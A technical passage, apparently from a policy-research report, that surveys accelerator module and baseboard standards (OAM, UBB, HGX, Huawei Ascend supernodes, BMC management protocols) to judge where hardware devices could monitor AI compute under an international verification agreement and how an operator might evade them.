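A verifier can look up every pin, unlike on NVIDIA's SXM2 socket. Only the 15 test pins, the eight management pins and perhaps the seventh link need an explanation from the accelerator's maker. An interposer could leave the test pins unconnected, since modules are required to work without them. The management links are harder to leave unconnected, because version 1.5 lists them as optional but states that some modules need them.

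A common device can safely rely on only some of the slow pins. Version 1.0 required the serial port, the second slow bus and the management links, but version 1.5 made them all optional. The SMBus and the main JTAG port stayed mandatory throughout. The server's management controller can read the module's voltage, current, power and temperature over the SMBus. The Open Compute Project recommends an accuracy of 2% for the electrical readings and 3°C for temperature.

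JTAG can reveal much more, because engineers use it to dump a chip's registers and memory. A verifier with that access could inspect the workload directly, but could also copy the prover's model. Under the draft, makers are to disable this kind of debugging for remote users and restore it only for someone with physical access or a cryptographically authorised token. The accelerator maker would presumably decide who gets a token in most cases. A prover would have good reason to refuse a device with a live JTAG connection, however carefully both sides had inspected it.

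A device that enforces rules as well as checking them could use some of the control pins. The host raises one input once its power supplies are stable, which switches on the module's voltage regulators. Other inputs signal the accelerator to cut its power in stages, with the size of each stage set by the vendor. An interposer could keep the accelerator off by holding the first input low. The prover could bypass this control by soldering one wire, so the control would need the same sealed enclosure as the rest of the device.

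### Two modules with the same connectors

AMD's MI350X and Intel's Gaudi 3 are both OAM modules. The table compares the MI350X with the air-cooled HL-325L version of Gaudi 3.

| | AMD MI350X | Intel Gaudi 3 HL-325L |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1,000 W | 900 W |
| Host link | PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes |
| Links to other accelerators | 7 Infinity Fabric links, up to 153 GB/s each | 24 Ethernet ports of 200 Gb/s |
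| Memory | 288 GB | 128 GB |
| Baseboard | AMD's MI350X platform | Intel's HLB-325 |

The host links match, but a Gaudi 3 could not replace one of the accelerators on AMD's board. It would send Ethernet over wires that the other seven accelerators use for Infinity Fabric, AMD's own link protocol. It might start up and communicate with the host over PCIe, but it couldn't work with the other accelerators.

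Replacing all eight modules would not necessarily help, because baseboards can also differ in how they wire the modules together. OCP's draft defines four layouts, including one that links every module directly to every other and one that routes traffic through separate switch boards. Five pins identify the layout to the module. Intel's baseboard links all eight Gaudi modules directly and has no switch chip, so it would not suit an accelerator designed to use one.

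Firmware also ties a module to its maker, since OCP requires secure boot. The baseboard has its own software, and ServeTheHome shows a separate management controller on AMD's MI350 board. OCP complains in *OCP GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces* that different vendors' management interfaces have "little commonality", even though the specification gives them the same pins.

Power and cooling vary even within one company's range. AMD rates the liquid-cooled MI355X at 1,400 watts, above the 1,000 watts in OCP's draft, so a baseboard that only meets the draft may not be able to run it. In 2019 Zhao and colleagues estimated that air cooling would reach its limit at about 450 watts, but the MI350X is now air-cooled at more than twice that. Intel's module also exceeds the early limits. Supermicro lists it at 2.95 kg with a circuit board 4.7 mm thick, whereas version 1.0 allowed 2 kg for the module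 and heat sink together and a board about 3.2 mm thick.

These differences matter less for a verification device than for swapping accelerators. A passive interposer only has to carry the signals, whether they are Ethernet or Infinity Fabric, but an interposer that reads the traffic must be able to decode both protocols.

### How closely UBB 2.0 matches HGX

OCP decided to base UBB 2.0 on NVIDIA's specification for the H100 baseboard. According to the Open Compute Project's *NVIDIA Contributes H100 Tensor Core-based HGX Baseboard Physical Spec to OCP OAI*, the working group would make the two designs converge "as much as possible", including in board size, host interfaces, management interfaces and power delivery.

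The size does match. AMD describes its MI350X platform as compatible with UBB 2.0 and gives its dimensions as 417 by 553 mm. That is a millimetre more than NVIDIA's board in one direction, probably because of rounding. Earlier baseboards seem to have had a different shape. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Open Acceleration Specification AI Server Design Guide (2023)*, a repost of a Chinese guide, gives the size of the UBB of the version 1.5 era as 16.7 by 21 inches, or about 424 by 533 mm.

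Both boards also give each accelerator a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link to the host and run on about 54 volts, but AMD's can draw more power. Eight MI350X modules can draw 8,000 watts, while Norton and Ober put the limit for the whole H100 board at 6,860 watts. AMD's board must therefore have more power contacts or put more current through each. Eight MI355X modules would draw 11,200 watts, and a meter at the edge would have to handle that load.

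Servers on sale are further evidence that the boards are converging. The reseller ServerMonkey sells Dell's PowerEdge XE9680 with NVIDIA's H100 or H200, AMD's MI300X or Intel's Gaudi 3 in the same chassis. This shows that one enclosure and cooling system can serve three companies' boards. But Dell may fit a different midplane or different cables for each, so a shared chassis does not prove that the edge connectors match pin for pin. A single misplaced clock or reset signal would stop a device that plugs into those connectors from working.

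The boards have converged least in management, and a device would need to exchange messages with a different controller on each. UBB 2.0 has largely achieved mechanical compatibility with the H100 generation of HGX and seems to have achieved much of the electrical compatibility, at least for the host links. The protocols are compatible only up to PCIe, which just moves packets. A monitor could read the address and length of every PCIe packet on all three boards, but it would need each vendor's documentation to tell a command from part of a model.

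The match is also with the H100 board, and NVIDIA has since changed the connections for the B300.

### Which accelerators use OAM, and for how long

AMD uses OAM for the MI350X and MI355X. AMD designed the MI350X baseboard as a direct replacement for the one in MI325X systems, so owners can keep the rest of the server. Intel (2025) lists Gaudi 2 as a 600-watt OAM 1.1 module and Gaudi 3 as a 900-watt OAM 2.0 module. Each has its own baseboard, and Intel accelerators with both the old and new connector spacing are in use.

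Chinese companies have worked on OAM from the beginning. Baidu co-wrote the first version, and Baidu, the server maker Inspur and the equipment maker H3C are among the contributors to the draft of version 2.0. NVIDIA and Huawei did not contribute to the draft. The Chinese design guide covers complete OAM servers for training large models, which suggests that server makers in China expected to build them. But a company can contribute to a standard without selling accelerators that follow it, so a verifier would have to check whether each Chinese accelerator does.

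OAM may not have much of a future at the largest scale. In August 2024 the leaders of the OCP group behind it told members that activity had fallen noticeably. In their message, in Open Compute Project's *OCP-SVR-OAI-Open_Accelerator_Infrastructure* (2023), they explained that new systems needed more power than the specification allowed. Designers had also begun to plan whole racks at a time, and the biggest customers wanted their own layouts, which made it harder to agree on common parts. PCIe cards were starting to take over among accelerators below 1 kilowatt. The leaders considered the move to custom designs contrary to what OCP's members wanted and proposed a survey, a workshop and a new roadmap.

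AMD's Helios, a rack-scale system for 2026, is part of the same shift. AMD's eight-accelerator platforms use OAM, but Helios may not. NVIDIA dropped the separate GPU module when it moved from HGX boards to racks. States that negotiated an agreement around the OAM connector would need to inspect a Helios tray before assuming that the agreement covered it. If AMD has put the Helios accelerators on a board of a different shape, an OAM interposer would work only in the smaller servers.

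### A device under the module

One interposer design could plausibly serve AMD's and Intel's current modules. OCP specifies the exact connector parts, and the connector has no male and female versions, so the same family of parts could go on both faces of the interposer. The interposer would not fit NVIDIA's SXM modules or Gaudi 2. It might need two connector heights, since Gaudi 3 uses the 8 mm connector and other modules can use the 5 mm one.

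Like an SXM interposer, it could observe all the accelerator's traffic except what passes between the chip and its own memory. The observable traffic on an MI350X is about 1.2 terabytes a second, and the seven Infinity Fabric links carry almost 90% of it. Developing a chip that could follow all 128 lanes, in two or more protocols, would be a demanding project in itself.

A simpler interposer could pass the fast lanes through and measure only the current on the 48-volt pins. It would produce a separate and potentially very detailed power trace for each accelerator, in the same form for AMD and Intel, without decoding either company's protocol. The trace would also be hard for the prover to forge, because it measures the current the accelerator draws, while SMBus readings come from the module's own firmware. To hide work from the meter, the prover would have to bring in power by another route,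 which a sealed enclosure should expose. The prover could still run a pointless load to disguise one kind of work as another.

Even a simple interposer weakens the fast signals, but with OAM an engineer can estimate by how much. In an example in OCP's draft, a signal between two modules may lose 30 decibels, so that a thousandth of its power arrives. Each module, with its connector, may use up 8 decibels, which leaves 14 for the baseboard. The losses from the interposers at both ends of every link would have to fit within those 14 decibels. A new baseboard with shorter or better wiring could make room for them. On an existing board, whether they fit depends on how much margin the designer left.

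Space is also tight because the reference design puts the modules about a millimetre apart. The interposer therefore cannot stick out at the sides, and any monitoring chip has to fit in the few millimetres below the module. The interposer would raise the module by at least 5 mm, causing the same problems with screws and cold plates as it would under an SXM module. Pressing the module into place can take up to 344 newtons per connector, so the force for both connectors can reach roughly the weight of a 70 kg person.

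### A device at the edge of the baseboard

Monitoring at the baseboard's edge could cover more accelerators. The boards for NVIDIA's H100, H200 and B200, AMD's MI350X and Intel's Gaudi 3 each have eight PCIe 5.0 links and nearly the same outline, so they could all share one monitoring chip and much of the circuit around it. The chip and circuit could go in the midplane, as on an HGX server. A maker such as Dell, which already sells one chassis for three brands, would have the least work to do. It would probably still need a slightly different board for each brand, unless the pin assignments are identical.

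How much the device would observe depends on the brand. On an AMD board, each module's seven links go to its seven neighbours, so traffic to other servers leaves over PCIe. A monitor on the PCIe links would therefore cover the traffic between servers in a large training run, but it would miss the traffic among the eight accelerators, which can reach about 4.3 terabytes a second over 28 links, compared with 1 terabyte a second over PCIe. Gaudi 3 has its own Ethernet ports, and Intel's baseboard brings some of them out through separate connectors, so the device would need a second tap. It would also need one for NVIDIA's B300.

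The prover could encrypt the data or add a hidden connection, as on an HGX board. The OAM specification also provides for a JTAG debugging connector on the baseboard, and a cable from it could carry data past a monitor at the edge. JTAG is slow compared with PCIe, but it might be fast enough to extract the results of a training run over days. The enclosure would have to cover the connector, or inspectors could check that the server maker had left it off.

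Fitting the device would be much like fitting it to an HGX server. It would be realistic for new machines and slow for existing ones, but it would leave the accelerators, their heat sinks and the fast links between them untouched.

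## Huawei's Ascend modules, servers and supernodes

Huawei sells its Ascend accelerators, which it calls neural processing units (NPUs), in three forms: PCIe cards, servers with eight accelerators, and "supernodes" or SuperPoDs, which join hundreds or thousands of accelerators across many racks. An agreement covering Chinese data centres would have to deal with all three. Huawei publishes the external dimensions and input voltages of its machines and, since 2025, the protocol its accelerators use to communicate. It does not seem to have published the size, connector, pin assignments or supply voltage of the modules in its training servers, so we can't tell from public documents whether a device made for an AMD or NVIDIA module would fit under an Ascend one.

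### From a card to a 100-kilowatt cabinet

The cards are the best documented of Huawei's Ascend products. Huawei's *Atlas 300T Pro Training Card User Guide (Model 9000)* describes a full-height, full-length, two-slot card with one Ascend 910, the accelerator Huawei launched in 2019. The newer Atlas 350 went on sale in March 2026. Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a set of notes based largely on Huawei's documents, describes it as having the same general shape, with a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link. The host connector is therefore an industry standard.

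But the Atlas 350 has a second connector for direct links to other cards. Two cards can exchange 424 gigabytes a second over this connector, more than three times what the PCIe link carries. None of that traffic would pass through a device between the card and its slot.

Huawei's eight-accelerator server, the Atlas 800, comes in two versions. The model 9000 has four of Huawei's own Kunpeng CPUs, and the model 9010 has two Intel CPUs. Huawei describes each version on a separate page titled *Atlas 800 Training Server*. TechInsights, a chip analysis firm, describes the accelerators in the Atlas 800 as modules and puts the Ascend 910 at 310 watts, or 350 watts for a complete card.

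| Product | Accelerators and CPUs | Published size | Published power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 350 card | 1 Ascend 950PR | Full-height, full-length, two slots wide | Under 600 W |
| Atlas 800, model 9000 | 8 Ascend 910, 4 Kunpeng | 4 rack units | 200–240 V AC or 240 V DC, up to 5.6 kW |
| Atlas 800, model 9010 | 8 Ascend 910, 2 Intel | 4 rack units | 200–240 V AC or 240 V DC, up to 5.6 kW |
| Atlas 900 PoD cabinet | 64 Ascend, 32 Kunpeng | 47 rack units | 200–240 V AC or 240 V DC, up to 43 kW |
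| Atlas 950 cabinet | 64 Ascend 950DT, 16 CPUs | 2,250 × 600 × 1,400 mm | Two feeds, each 380 V AC or 240/336 V DC, about 100 kW |

The figures for the two cabinets come from Huawei's *Atlas 900 PoD* and *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications*. All the voltages are inlet voltages. Power supplies inside the machine convert them to a lower voltage for the accelerators, but Huawei's specification lists don't include that voltage.

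Huawei is much more precise about parts that customers may want to add. Its *Atlas 800 Training Server User Guide (Model 9010)* lists each PCIe slot's connector width, the number of working lanes and the CPU it belongs to. The same server takes a network card in OCP's standard format. Huawei also gives connector details for at least one accelerator module, the Atlas 200 for cameras, robots and drones, which measures 52.6 by 38.5 by 8.5 mm and has a 144-pin connector (*Atlas AI Computing Solution Data*, 2021). Customers have to design that module into their own products, whereas the training modules arrive fitted in a server. The missing drawings of the training modules may just mean that few customers have needed them.

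### Did Huawei adopt OAM?

*New Open Accelerator Infrastructure (OAI) sub-project to launch* (Zhao, Tavallaei and Ding) lists Huawei among the companies collaborating on the first OAM specification, both as a maker of AI chips and as a server maker. But the list also includes NVIDIA, which kept using SXM. Huawei did not contribute to the draft of version 2.0, and neither Huawei nor OCP appears to have stated that any Ascend module follows any version of the specification.

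The dates make it a little less likely that the original Ascend 910 module followed the OCP specification. Huawei launched the chip in 2019 and OCP released version 1.0 in July of that year, so Huawei had probably designed much of its module before the specification was final. Power would not have been an obstacle, since version 1.0 allowed 350 watts even at 12 volts.

One unofficial database, EvoKernel's *昇腾 950* ("Ascend 950"), labels the chip "OAM" without a visible source. The label is poor evidence about the chip's connector, because the same database overstates the chip's speed by a factor of almost three. It lists 256 gigabytes of memory and 1,500 teraflops at 16-bit precision, while Lockwood, working from Huawei's white paper, gives 144 gigabytes and 547 teraflops for the fastest version.

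It is still unclear whether an Ascend module fits an OAM socket. Anyone with an Ascend module could find out quickly by measuring it with calipers, as Benchoff did with NVIDIA's SXM2 module. Negotiators could do this or ask Huawei for the drawings.

### Inside CloudMatrix384

More is public about how Huawei's larger systems move data. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a supernode of 384 Ascend 910 accelerators and 192 Kunpeng CPUs in 16 racks. Twelve racks hold 48 computing nodes, four to a rack, and the other four racks hold switches. CloudMatrix384 is Huawei Cloud's version of the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which uses the Ascend 910C.

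Each node has eight accelerators, four CPUs and seven switch chips. All twelve processors connect to the switch chips through UnifiedBus (UB), Huawei's counterpart to NVLink. Each accelerator package contains two computing dies, each with seven UB transceivers, presumably one per switch chip. Each switch chip has another 16 links to the switch racks, which makes 112 fast links out of each node and 5,376 out of all 48 nodes.

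The supernode has three separate networks:

- The UB plane is the scale-up network. It joins all the accelerators and CPUs, in every node, and lets them read one another's memory.
- The RDMA plane is the scale-out network, which connects the supernode to other supernodes. Only accelerators use it, through their own interfaces, and it runs over Ethernet.
- The VPC plane (for "virtual private cloud") connects the supernode to the rest of the data centre. It carries storage, management and user traffic through a Qingtian card, a network card with its own processor, attached to one CPU in each node.

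In CloudMatrix384, bandwidth between nodes is within 3% of the bandwidth inside one, whereas in an eight-GPU HGX server it drops sharply at the edge of the node. Latency between CloudMatrix384 nodes is less than a microsecond higher than inside one. Going by Huawei's bandwidth figure for the 910C, a verifier monitoring everything that leaves a CloudMatrix384 node would have to follow roughly 6 terabytes a second, nearly the combined bandwidth of all the NVLink connections on an H200 board.

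The CPUs also communicate with the accelerators over UB. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* shows no equivalent of the eight PCIe host links that make the edge of the other companies' baseboards a promising place to attach the module.

Shared memory causes another problem. A node could load a model from storage through its own Qingtian card, and an accelerator in a second node could then read the model over UB. A device on the second node's network card would detect neither transfer.

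Keeping the RDMA and VPC planes separate helps a verifier, because a training run that spans several supernodes would normally use the RDMA plane, which has no storage or management traffic to sort through. But many jobs don't need a second supernode. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes running DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, by splitting it into parts called experts and spreading them over as many as 320 dies, or 160 accelerators. The experts exchange their results over UB. A tap on the RDMA plane would miss that traffic, but it would pick up some of the work, since the plane can carry stored intermediate results from the accelerators that process a prompt to those that generate the answer. Huawei also plans to merge the RDMA and VPC planes eventually, which would remove the advantage of having them separate.

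The published diagrams of the node are logical diagrams, which show how the components are connected but not how big the board is, whether an accelerator can be removed, or what connector is under it.

### The Ascend 950 generation

In his September 2025 keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) announced a much larger successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for the fourth quarter of 2026. It would have 8,192 Ascend 950DT accelerators in 160 cabinets, 32 of them for switches, and would cover 1,000 square metres. Optical links would connect all the cabinets.

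Huawei has kept fairly close to that schedule. *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (Li, 2026) reported that Huawei would first show the system publicly at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. Ascend 950 supernodes were in commercial use by mid-September, according to *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (TechNode, 2026). Huawei Cloud began selling access to Ascend 950 clusters in China on September 30 and to foreign customers on November 30, according to *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (TechNode, 2026).

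The size of these supernodes is less clear. Huawei's product page lists the Atlas 950 with 64 or 1,024 accelerators, and the larger version is only an eighth of the announced maximum. Huawei may have built the full version for a few customers, or it may still be developing it. Supernode size matters to a verifier because it determines how much work can stay on the UB network.

Huawei's older 384-accelerator supernodes still matter because Huawei has deployed so many. It had deployed more than 300 by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later. If all were full, they would contain over 384,000 accelerators.

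The same wires on an Ascend 950 may carry different protocols in different servers, which complicates the design of an external device. According to Lockwood, the chip has 72 fast lanes, grouped into 18 ports of four. All 18 ports can carry UB, for a total of about 2 terabytes a second. Four of them can instead form a 16-lane PCIe link, and two can carry UB messages over Ethernet.

Huawei's page for the Atlas 950 lists 1.68 terabytes a second of UB bandwidth per accelerator, which is exactly what 15 ports would provide. That would leave three of the 18 ports, and a 16-lane PCIe link needs four. The accelerators in an Atlas 950 therefore probably don't have the 16-lane host link found on HGX and OAM boards, although the page lists PCIe 5.0 among the cabinet's specifications.

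### What an open link specification provides

Huawei released the UnifiedBus 2.0 specification on the day it announced the Atlas 950, and invited other companies to build products using the protocol. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode Specification (Download Included)*, which calls the protocol by its Chinese name, Lingqu, reports that an update in May 2026 tightened the protocol details and added guides for firmware and operating systems.

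The public specification helps the maker of a verification module mainly by describing UB messages. An engineer could design a chip that recognises where a message starts, where it is going and how much data it carries, without signing an agreement with Huawei. The engineer could also test part of the design without an Ascend server, because Huawei and academic partners offer a network simulator that follows the specification, as well as platforms for checking protocols and building prototypes. Inspectors from both sides could check the device's behaviour against the same specification.

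UnifiedBus might allow a module to join the network as another device. Liao (2025), chief scientist of Huawei's chip company HiSilicon, explains that any port can connect to any type of device without translating between protocols. Since devices on the network can read one another's memory, a verification module could in principle read an accelerator's memory directly, without a board under the accelerator or a tap on a cable. This would provide much more information than counting messages.

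The weakness is that the module needs permission. Huawei's *UnifiedBus (UB) Service Core Software Architecture Reference Design* (2025) describes a management layer that configures the links and assigns resources, and other software that lends memory from one node to another. The prover would run this software and could show the module a harmless region of memory while the real work went on elsewhere, unless the verifier could independently check the configuration. The next section covers Huawei's management controllers, which are part of the same system.

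A link specification also omits most of what a hardware designer needs to attach a device. It can define how a lane behaves, but the maker of each board decides where the lane runs, which connector it passes through and how much signal is left at the far end. The specification also doesn't define what the data in a message means, so a verifier would need to understand Huawei's software to tell a model's weights from an accelerator's instructions.

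Version 2.0 also may not describe the machines already in use. The roughly one thousand Atlas 900 A3 supernodes run UnifiedBus 1.0, and Xu announced the release of the specification only for 2.0. The two versions may be similar, but a device maker would have to ask Huawei or run tests to find out. Patents could also be an obstacle, because the software design's Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and adapt the document but does not cover patents. Two governments could presumably resolve that in the agreement.

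### How the documents compare with HGX and OAM

| | NVIDIA HGX, H100 | OAM and its baseboard | Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socket under the accelerator | Pinout not public | Exact connectors and every pin | No public drawing known |
| Outline of the baseboard | 553 × 416 mm | 553 × 417 mm for AMD's | No public figure known |
| Connections leaving the board | Types, numbers and connector parts | Designed to follow HGX closely | Number of UB links in CloudMatrix384, but no connectors |
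| Supply to the accelerators | About 54 V at the board | 48 V nominal at the module | No public figure known |
| Fast links among accelerators | NVLink, for selected partners | Each vendor chooses | UnifiedBus 2.0 published |

Huawei publishes the format of UB messages but not the shape of an Ascend board, while NVIDIA publishes how to plug into an HGX board but not how to read NVLink. The Open Compute Project's OAM specification has the most complete mechanical detail, including the alignment pins, the springs and the areas of the baseboard where other components may not go.

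These gaps make planning harder, but they are weak evidence that the hardware is incompatible. Server makers worked from NVIDIA's confidential SXM2 drawings, and Huawei may well give its partners drawings under similar terms. Huawei (2026) advertises open access to its reference architecture for supernodes. If that includes board drawings, they could fill some of the empty cells in the table without a negotiation.

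### Attaching a device to the module, the board or the cabinet

We can't yet assume that a common device would fit under the accelerator. An OAM-style interposer would have enough wires, since OAM has positions for 128 fast lanes and the Ascend 950 uses 72, but the connector, the pin positions or the voltage could still rule it out. If an interposer did fit, it could observe as much as one under an SXM or OAM module.

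The prover could try to exploit the ports that change protocol by sending data out in Ethernet mode, which a monitor that decodes only UB might fail to read. The monitor would have to support every mode or at least raise an alarm when a port switches. Installation would probably be as hard as under a liquid-cooled SXM module, because the Atlas 950 is also liquid-cooled.

On a CloudMatrix384 board, the seven switch chips are the obvious place to monitor, because all the UB traffic among the node's accelerators and CPUs passes through them. If the traffic spreads evenly, a device at one switch chip would collect about a seventh of it, which might be enough for a random sample. But the prover could route undeclared work through the other six, so the verifier would need a device at every switch chip or a way to change which chip is monitored without warning. Devices at the switch chips would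 not cover the RDMA plane, which the accelerators reach through separate interfaces.

Only Huawei could easily add such a monitor. It could put a new circuit on the board, or change the switch chips' firmware so that they copy some of the traffic to an outside device. The firmware change might work on existing machines, but the evidence would then depend on a Huawei chip running Huawei code, which a US verifier would want to avoid. An NVIDIA or AMD baseboard would need a different circuit. The designs could share a processor for analysing and signing the samples, but probably not the part that collects them.

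The cabinet looks like a more promising place to attach verification devices. In CloudMatrix384, all the UB links between nodes end in the four switch racks, so an inspector could focus on a quarter of the racks without touching the accelerators. The devices would still have to cover 5,376 links, or a random selection of them, and would miss traffic that stayed inside a node. In the Atlas 950, the links between cabinets are optical. A fibre tap does not depend on the shape of the board, so the same optical parts might work in an NVIDIA cluster with a different protocol decoder.

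A prover could add an undeclared cable between cabinets, though inspectors are more likely to notice a cable than a wire soldered to a board. It could also avoid the taps by confining a job to one cabinet of 64 accelerators. Moving the taps outward, to the RDMA plane or its successor, would reduce their number but allow larger jobs to run without crossing one. Such a job could use up to 384 accelerators in CloudMatrix384, 1,024 in the Atlas 950 on Huawei's product page, and 8,192 in the version Xu announced, compared with 72 in NVIDIA's NVL72. A tap at the edge of the scale-up network would therefore leave a much larger blind spot in a Chinese data centre than in an American one, and the American side would probably object to an agreement that relied on it.

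Data-centre staff could fit taps to plug-in optical modules and cables without opening a server, but Huawei's next supernode, built around the Ascend 960, moves the optics onto the board, close to the chips. TechNode reports that 5,500 of these on-board optical units replace 40,000 plug-in modules in a system of 4,096 accelerators. The fibres would remain, but a device designed to replace a plug-in module would fit in far fewer places. Huawei plans to release the first Ascend 960 chips in the first quarter of 2027.

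## Baseboard management controllers and management protocols

Nearly every AI server has a baseboard management controller (BMC), whoever made its accelerators. The BMC collects temperatures, power readings and firmware versions from the rest of the machine and sends them to the operator over an ordinary network cable. A verification module could get this information from the BMC without fitting any vendor's socket. But the BMC belongs to the prover, and the data the accelerators process doesn't normally pass through it.

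### A small computer that stays on

A BMC has its own processor, memory and network port. The BMC keeps working even if the server has no operating system or its CPU has failed, according to openUBMC (2025), an open-source project that develops BMC software. Administrators use BMCs to restart servers, install firmware and find failing parts, often managing thousands of machines from one console.

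The most common BMC chip seems to be the AST2600 from the Taiwanese company ASPEED. *Add NVIDIA VR-NVL BMC* (Huang, 2026), a Linux kernel patch, adds support for the AST2600 that manages NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL platform. NVIDIA also puts an AST2600 on its BlueField network cards, so each card has its own BMC, separate from the server's. Nuvoton also makes BMC chips, and Huawei has designed its own.

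A server that is switched off but still plugged in supplies a little standby power to the BMC, but may not supply any to the accelerators. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* explains that the HGX H100 baseboard is missing from the BMC's inventory, by design, whenever the server is off. A verifier that relies on the BMC therefore can't easily tell a server that is off from one whose BMC has stopped reporting its GPUs.

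The BMC connects to temperature sensors, power supplies and accelerators over slow two-wire buses called I2C and I3C. It also controls the fans and can usually access the flash memory that holds the server's start-up firmware over another bus. A USB or PCIe link often connects it to the main processor. In the switch trays of the GB200 rack, for example, NVIDIA uses Ethernet over USB for that link and gives the operator a separate 1-gigabit network port.

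### How a power reading reaches the operator

A power reading from one GPU on an HGX baseboard goes through five stages before it reaches the operator's software, and the prover could alter it at any of them.

| Stage | What happens to the reading | How the prover could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A circuit near the GPU's voltage regulators measures current and voltage | Change the circuit or bring in power around it |
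| GPU firmware | The GPU averages the measurements and returns a number on request | Install modified firmware |
| Controller on the baseboard | A small computer collects the numbers from all eight GPUs and converts them to another format | Install modified firmware |
| Host BMC | The server's BMC combines them with readings from the rest of the server | Change the BMC's software or settings, or replace the BMC |
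| Management network | The combined data travels to the operator's software | Answer from a different machine, or edit the stored data |

Secure boot would stop most operators from changing the GPU's firmware, but a government might persuade or force the manufacturer to sign a modified version. The US government has the most influence over NVIDIA and the Chinese government over Huawei, so each could most easily manipulate its own country's accelerators.

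The host BMC is an easier target, since its software has to process the readings anyway. Raineri and Ramachandran (2025), in *Aggregating the Redfish Model for Expansion Modules*, explain that the BMC can copy some of the baseboard's data into its records but needs logic to merge other parts. In their example, one vendor lists the GPUs as a separate system from the CPUs, and another lists all the processors together. A verifier would get different descriptions of similar hardware even though both vendors are honest.

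A dishonest prover might not need a real server to produce BMC readings. openUBMC's *Introduction* (2025) lists product simulation among the project's developer tools, used to test BMC software without the hardware. A simulated BMC could return believable readings whether the real GPU was idle, busy or missing.

### The message standards

Most of these messages follow five standards. Intel led the development of IPMI, the oldest, and the industry body DMTF publishes the other four.

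| Standard | Where it works | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| IPMI | Between the operator and the BMC | Provides commands for reading sensors and logs, identifying parts and controlling power |
| Redfish | Between the operator and the BMC, and between the BMC and some accelerator boards | Gives each part of the server a web address where software can read its data or change its settings |
| MCTP | Inside the server | Gives each device an address and delivers messages to it |
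| PLDM | Inside the server, usually over MCTP | Defines messages for sensor readings, controls and firmware updates |
| SPDM | Inside the server, usually over MCTP | Lets a device prove its identity and sign a statement about its firmware |

DMTF's programme for an October 2025 workshop describes Redfish as a replacement for older interfaces such as IPMI, but many BMCs still support both.

MCTP helps a common module because its message format does not depend on the physical connection. A version of DMTF's host interface standard released in April 2025 covers I2C, I3C, USB and PCIe (DMTF, 2025). A module could send the same PLDM request to an accelerator over I2C in one server and over USB in another. It would still need a suitable connector for each, but the software that builds and reads the PLDM messages could stay the same.

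Other companies use these standards too. AMD's *Alveo Card Out-of-Band Management Specification for Server BMC* describes accelerator cards that respond to the BMC with PLDM messages over MCTP, although they also support AMD's own protocol. RISC-V International's *Bibliography*, part of a specification for servers with processors based on the open RISC-V design, cites all five standards.

The standards keep changing, so an agreement would need to specify which versions a module must support. A Redfish release in September 2025 added one schema (a formal description of a type of data) and updated 41 others.

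### What OCP requires of accelerators

These general standards leave many choices to the manufacturer, and OCP has been trying to narrow those choices for accelerators. Converge Digest's *OCP targets standard for GPU management* (2023) reports that Microsoft announced the effort in October 2023 with AMD, Google, Meta and NVIDIA. Intel and Huawei were not on that list.

Engineers from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google wrote version 0.5 of the main specification. Blocker, Bodner and colleagues, in *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, give one set of requirements for plug-in cards and another for baseboards with several accelerators:

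| Task | Plug-in card | Baseboard |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A memory chip lists the maker, product name, part number and serial number; the BMC then finds the card's controller through MCTP | The same kind of memory chip, plus a controller that the BMC reaches through Redfish |
| Telemetry | Temperature, power and health through PLDM, reliably once a second | Most readings through Redfish; urgent ones, such as power and temperature, through PLDM over I2C or I3C |
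| Firmware | PLDM reports the version and installs updates | Redfish installs updates |
| Attestation | The card signs a statement about its firmware through SPDM | The same, with the BMC in charge and the board's controller passing on the requests |

For attestation, the accelerator must hold a certificate, answer a challenge with a signature, and measure its firmware again each time. The new measurement stops the prover from reusing an old answer after changing the firmware. The memory chip used for discovery helps with an inventory but doesn't provide this protection, and somebody could copy its contents to another board.

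Some of these requirements could have changed since version 0.5. *GPU & Accelerator Management*, an unofficial overview from 2026, lists a version 0.9, and OCP may have newer drafts. In October 2025, Raineri and Ramachandran announced a new OCP group to standardise how Redfish describes whole servers with GPUs.

A related document lists the Redfish data that all GPU vendors should provide. In *GPU Profiles for Hyperscale Use Cases*, Sathappan, Ramachandran and Wu describe a tool that vendors can run to check their products against the list. They found it difficult to agree on which items should be mandatory. Designers of a verification module could use the tool to test a baseboard before attaching anything to it. But the tool checks only whether the board provides a power reading in the right form, so a correctly formatted false reading would presumably pass.

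OCP also accepts that vendors will need some messages of their own. For example, OpenBMC's code for NVIDIA GPUs puts each request in OCP's common format and labels it with NVIDIA's vendor number, but the commands inside are NVIDIA's, such as 3 for the current power draw, 6 for an energy counter and 15 for voltage. Another vendor could use 3 for a different command. The module would therefore need a table of commands for each vendor, which is much easier to supply than a new connector.

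The energy counter could be especially valuable to a verifier because the difference between two readings includes all the energy the GPU consumed in between, even if the readings are an hour apart. NVIDIA's fleet software, the NCX Infra Controller, reads sensors only once a minute by default, according to NVIDIA's reference for developers. Power readings at that rate would miss most short jobs and the rapid changes that help to distinguish training from other work. A verifier could use the energy counter to estimate total computing, though not to identify the type of work, and would have to account for counter resets.

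### OpenBMC and the server makers

Server makers run different software on their BMCs. Facebook's *Birth of "OpenBMC"* explains that the company found the existing software too closed to improve or troubleshoot quickly, so it wrote its own and released the code. OpenBMC now has many contributors. Its *Supported machines* list includes servers from Facebook, HPE, IBM, Intel and Supermicro, as well as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL and two machines from IEIT Systems, the Chinese company formerly called Inspur.

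Inspectors from both countries could examine open code and perhaps agree on a version, but they would still have to confirm that each BMC was running it. Many other servers use the manufacturer's own software, such as Dell's iDRAC.

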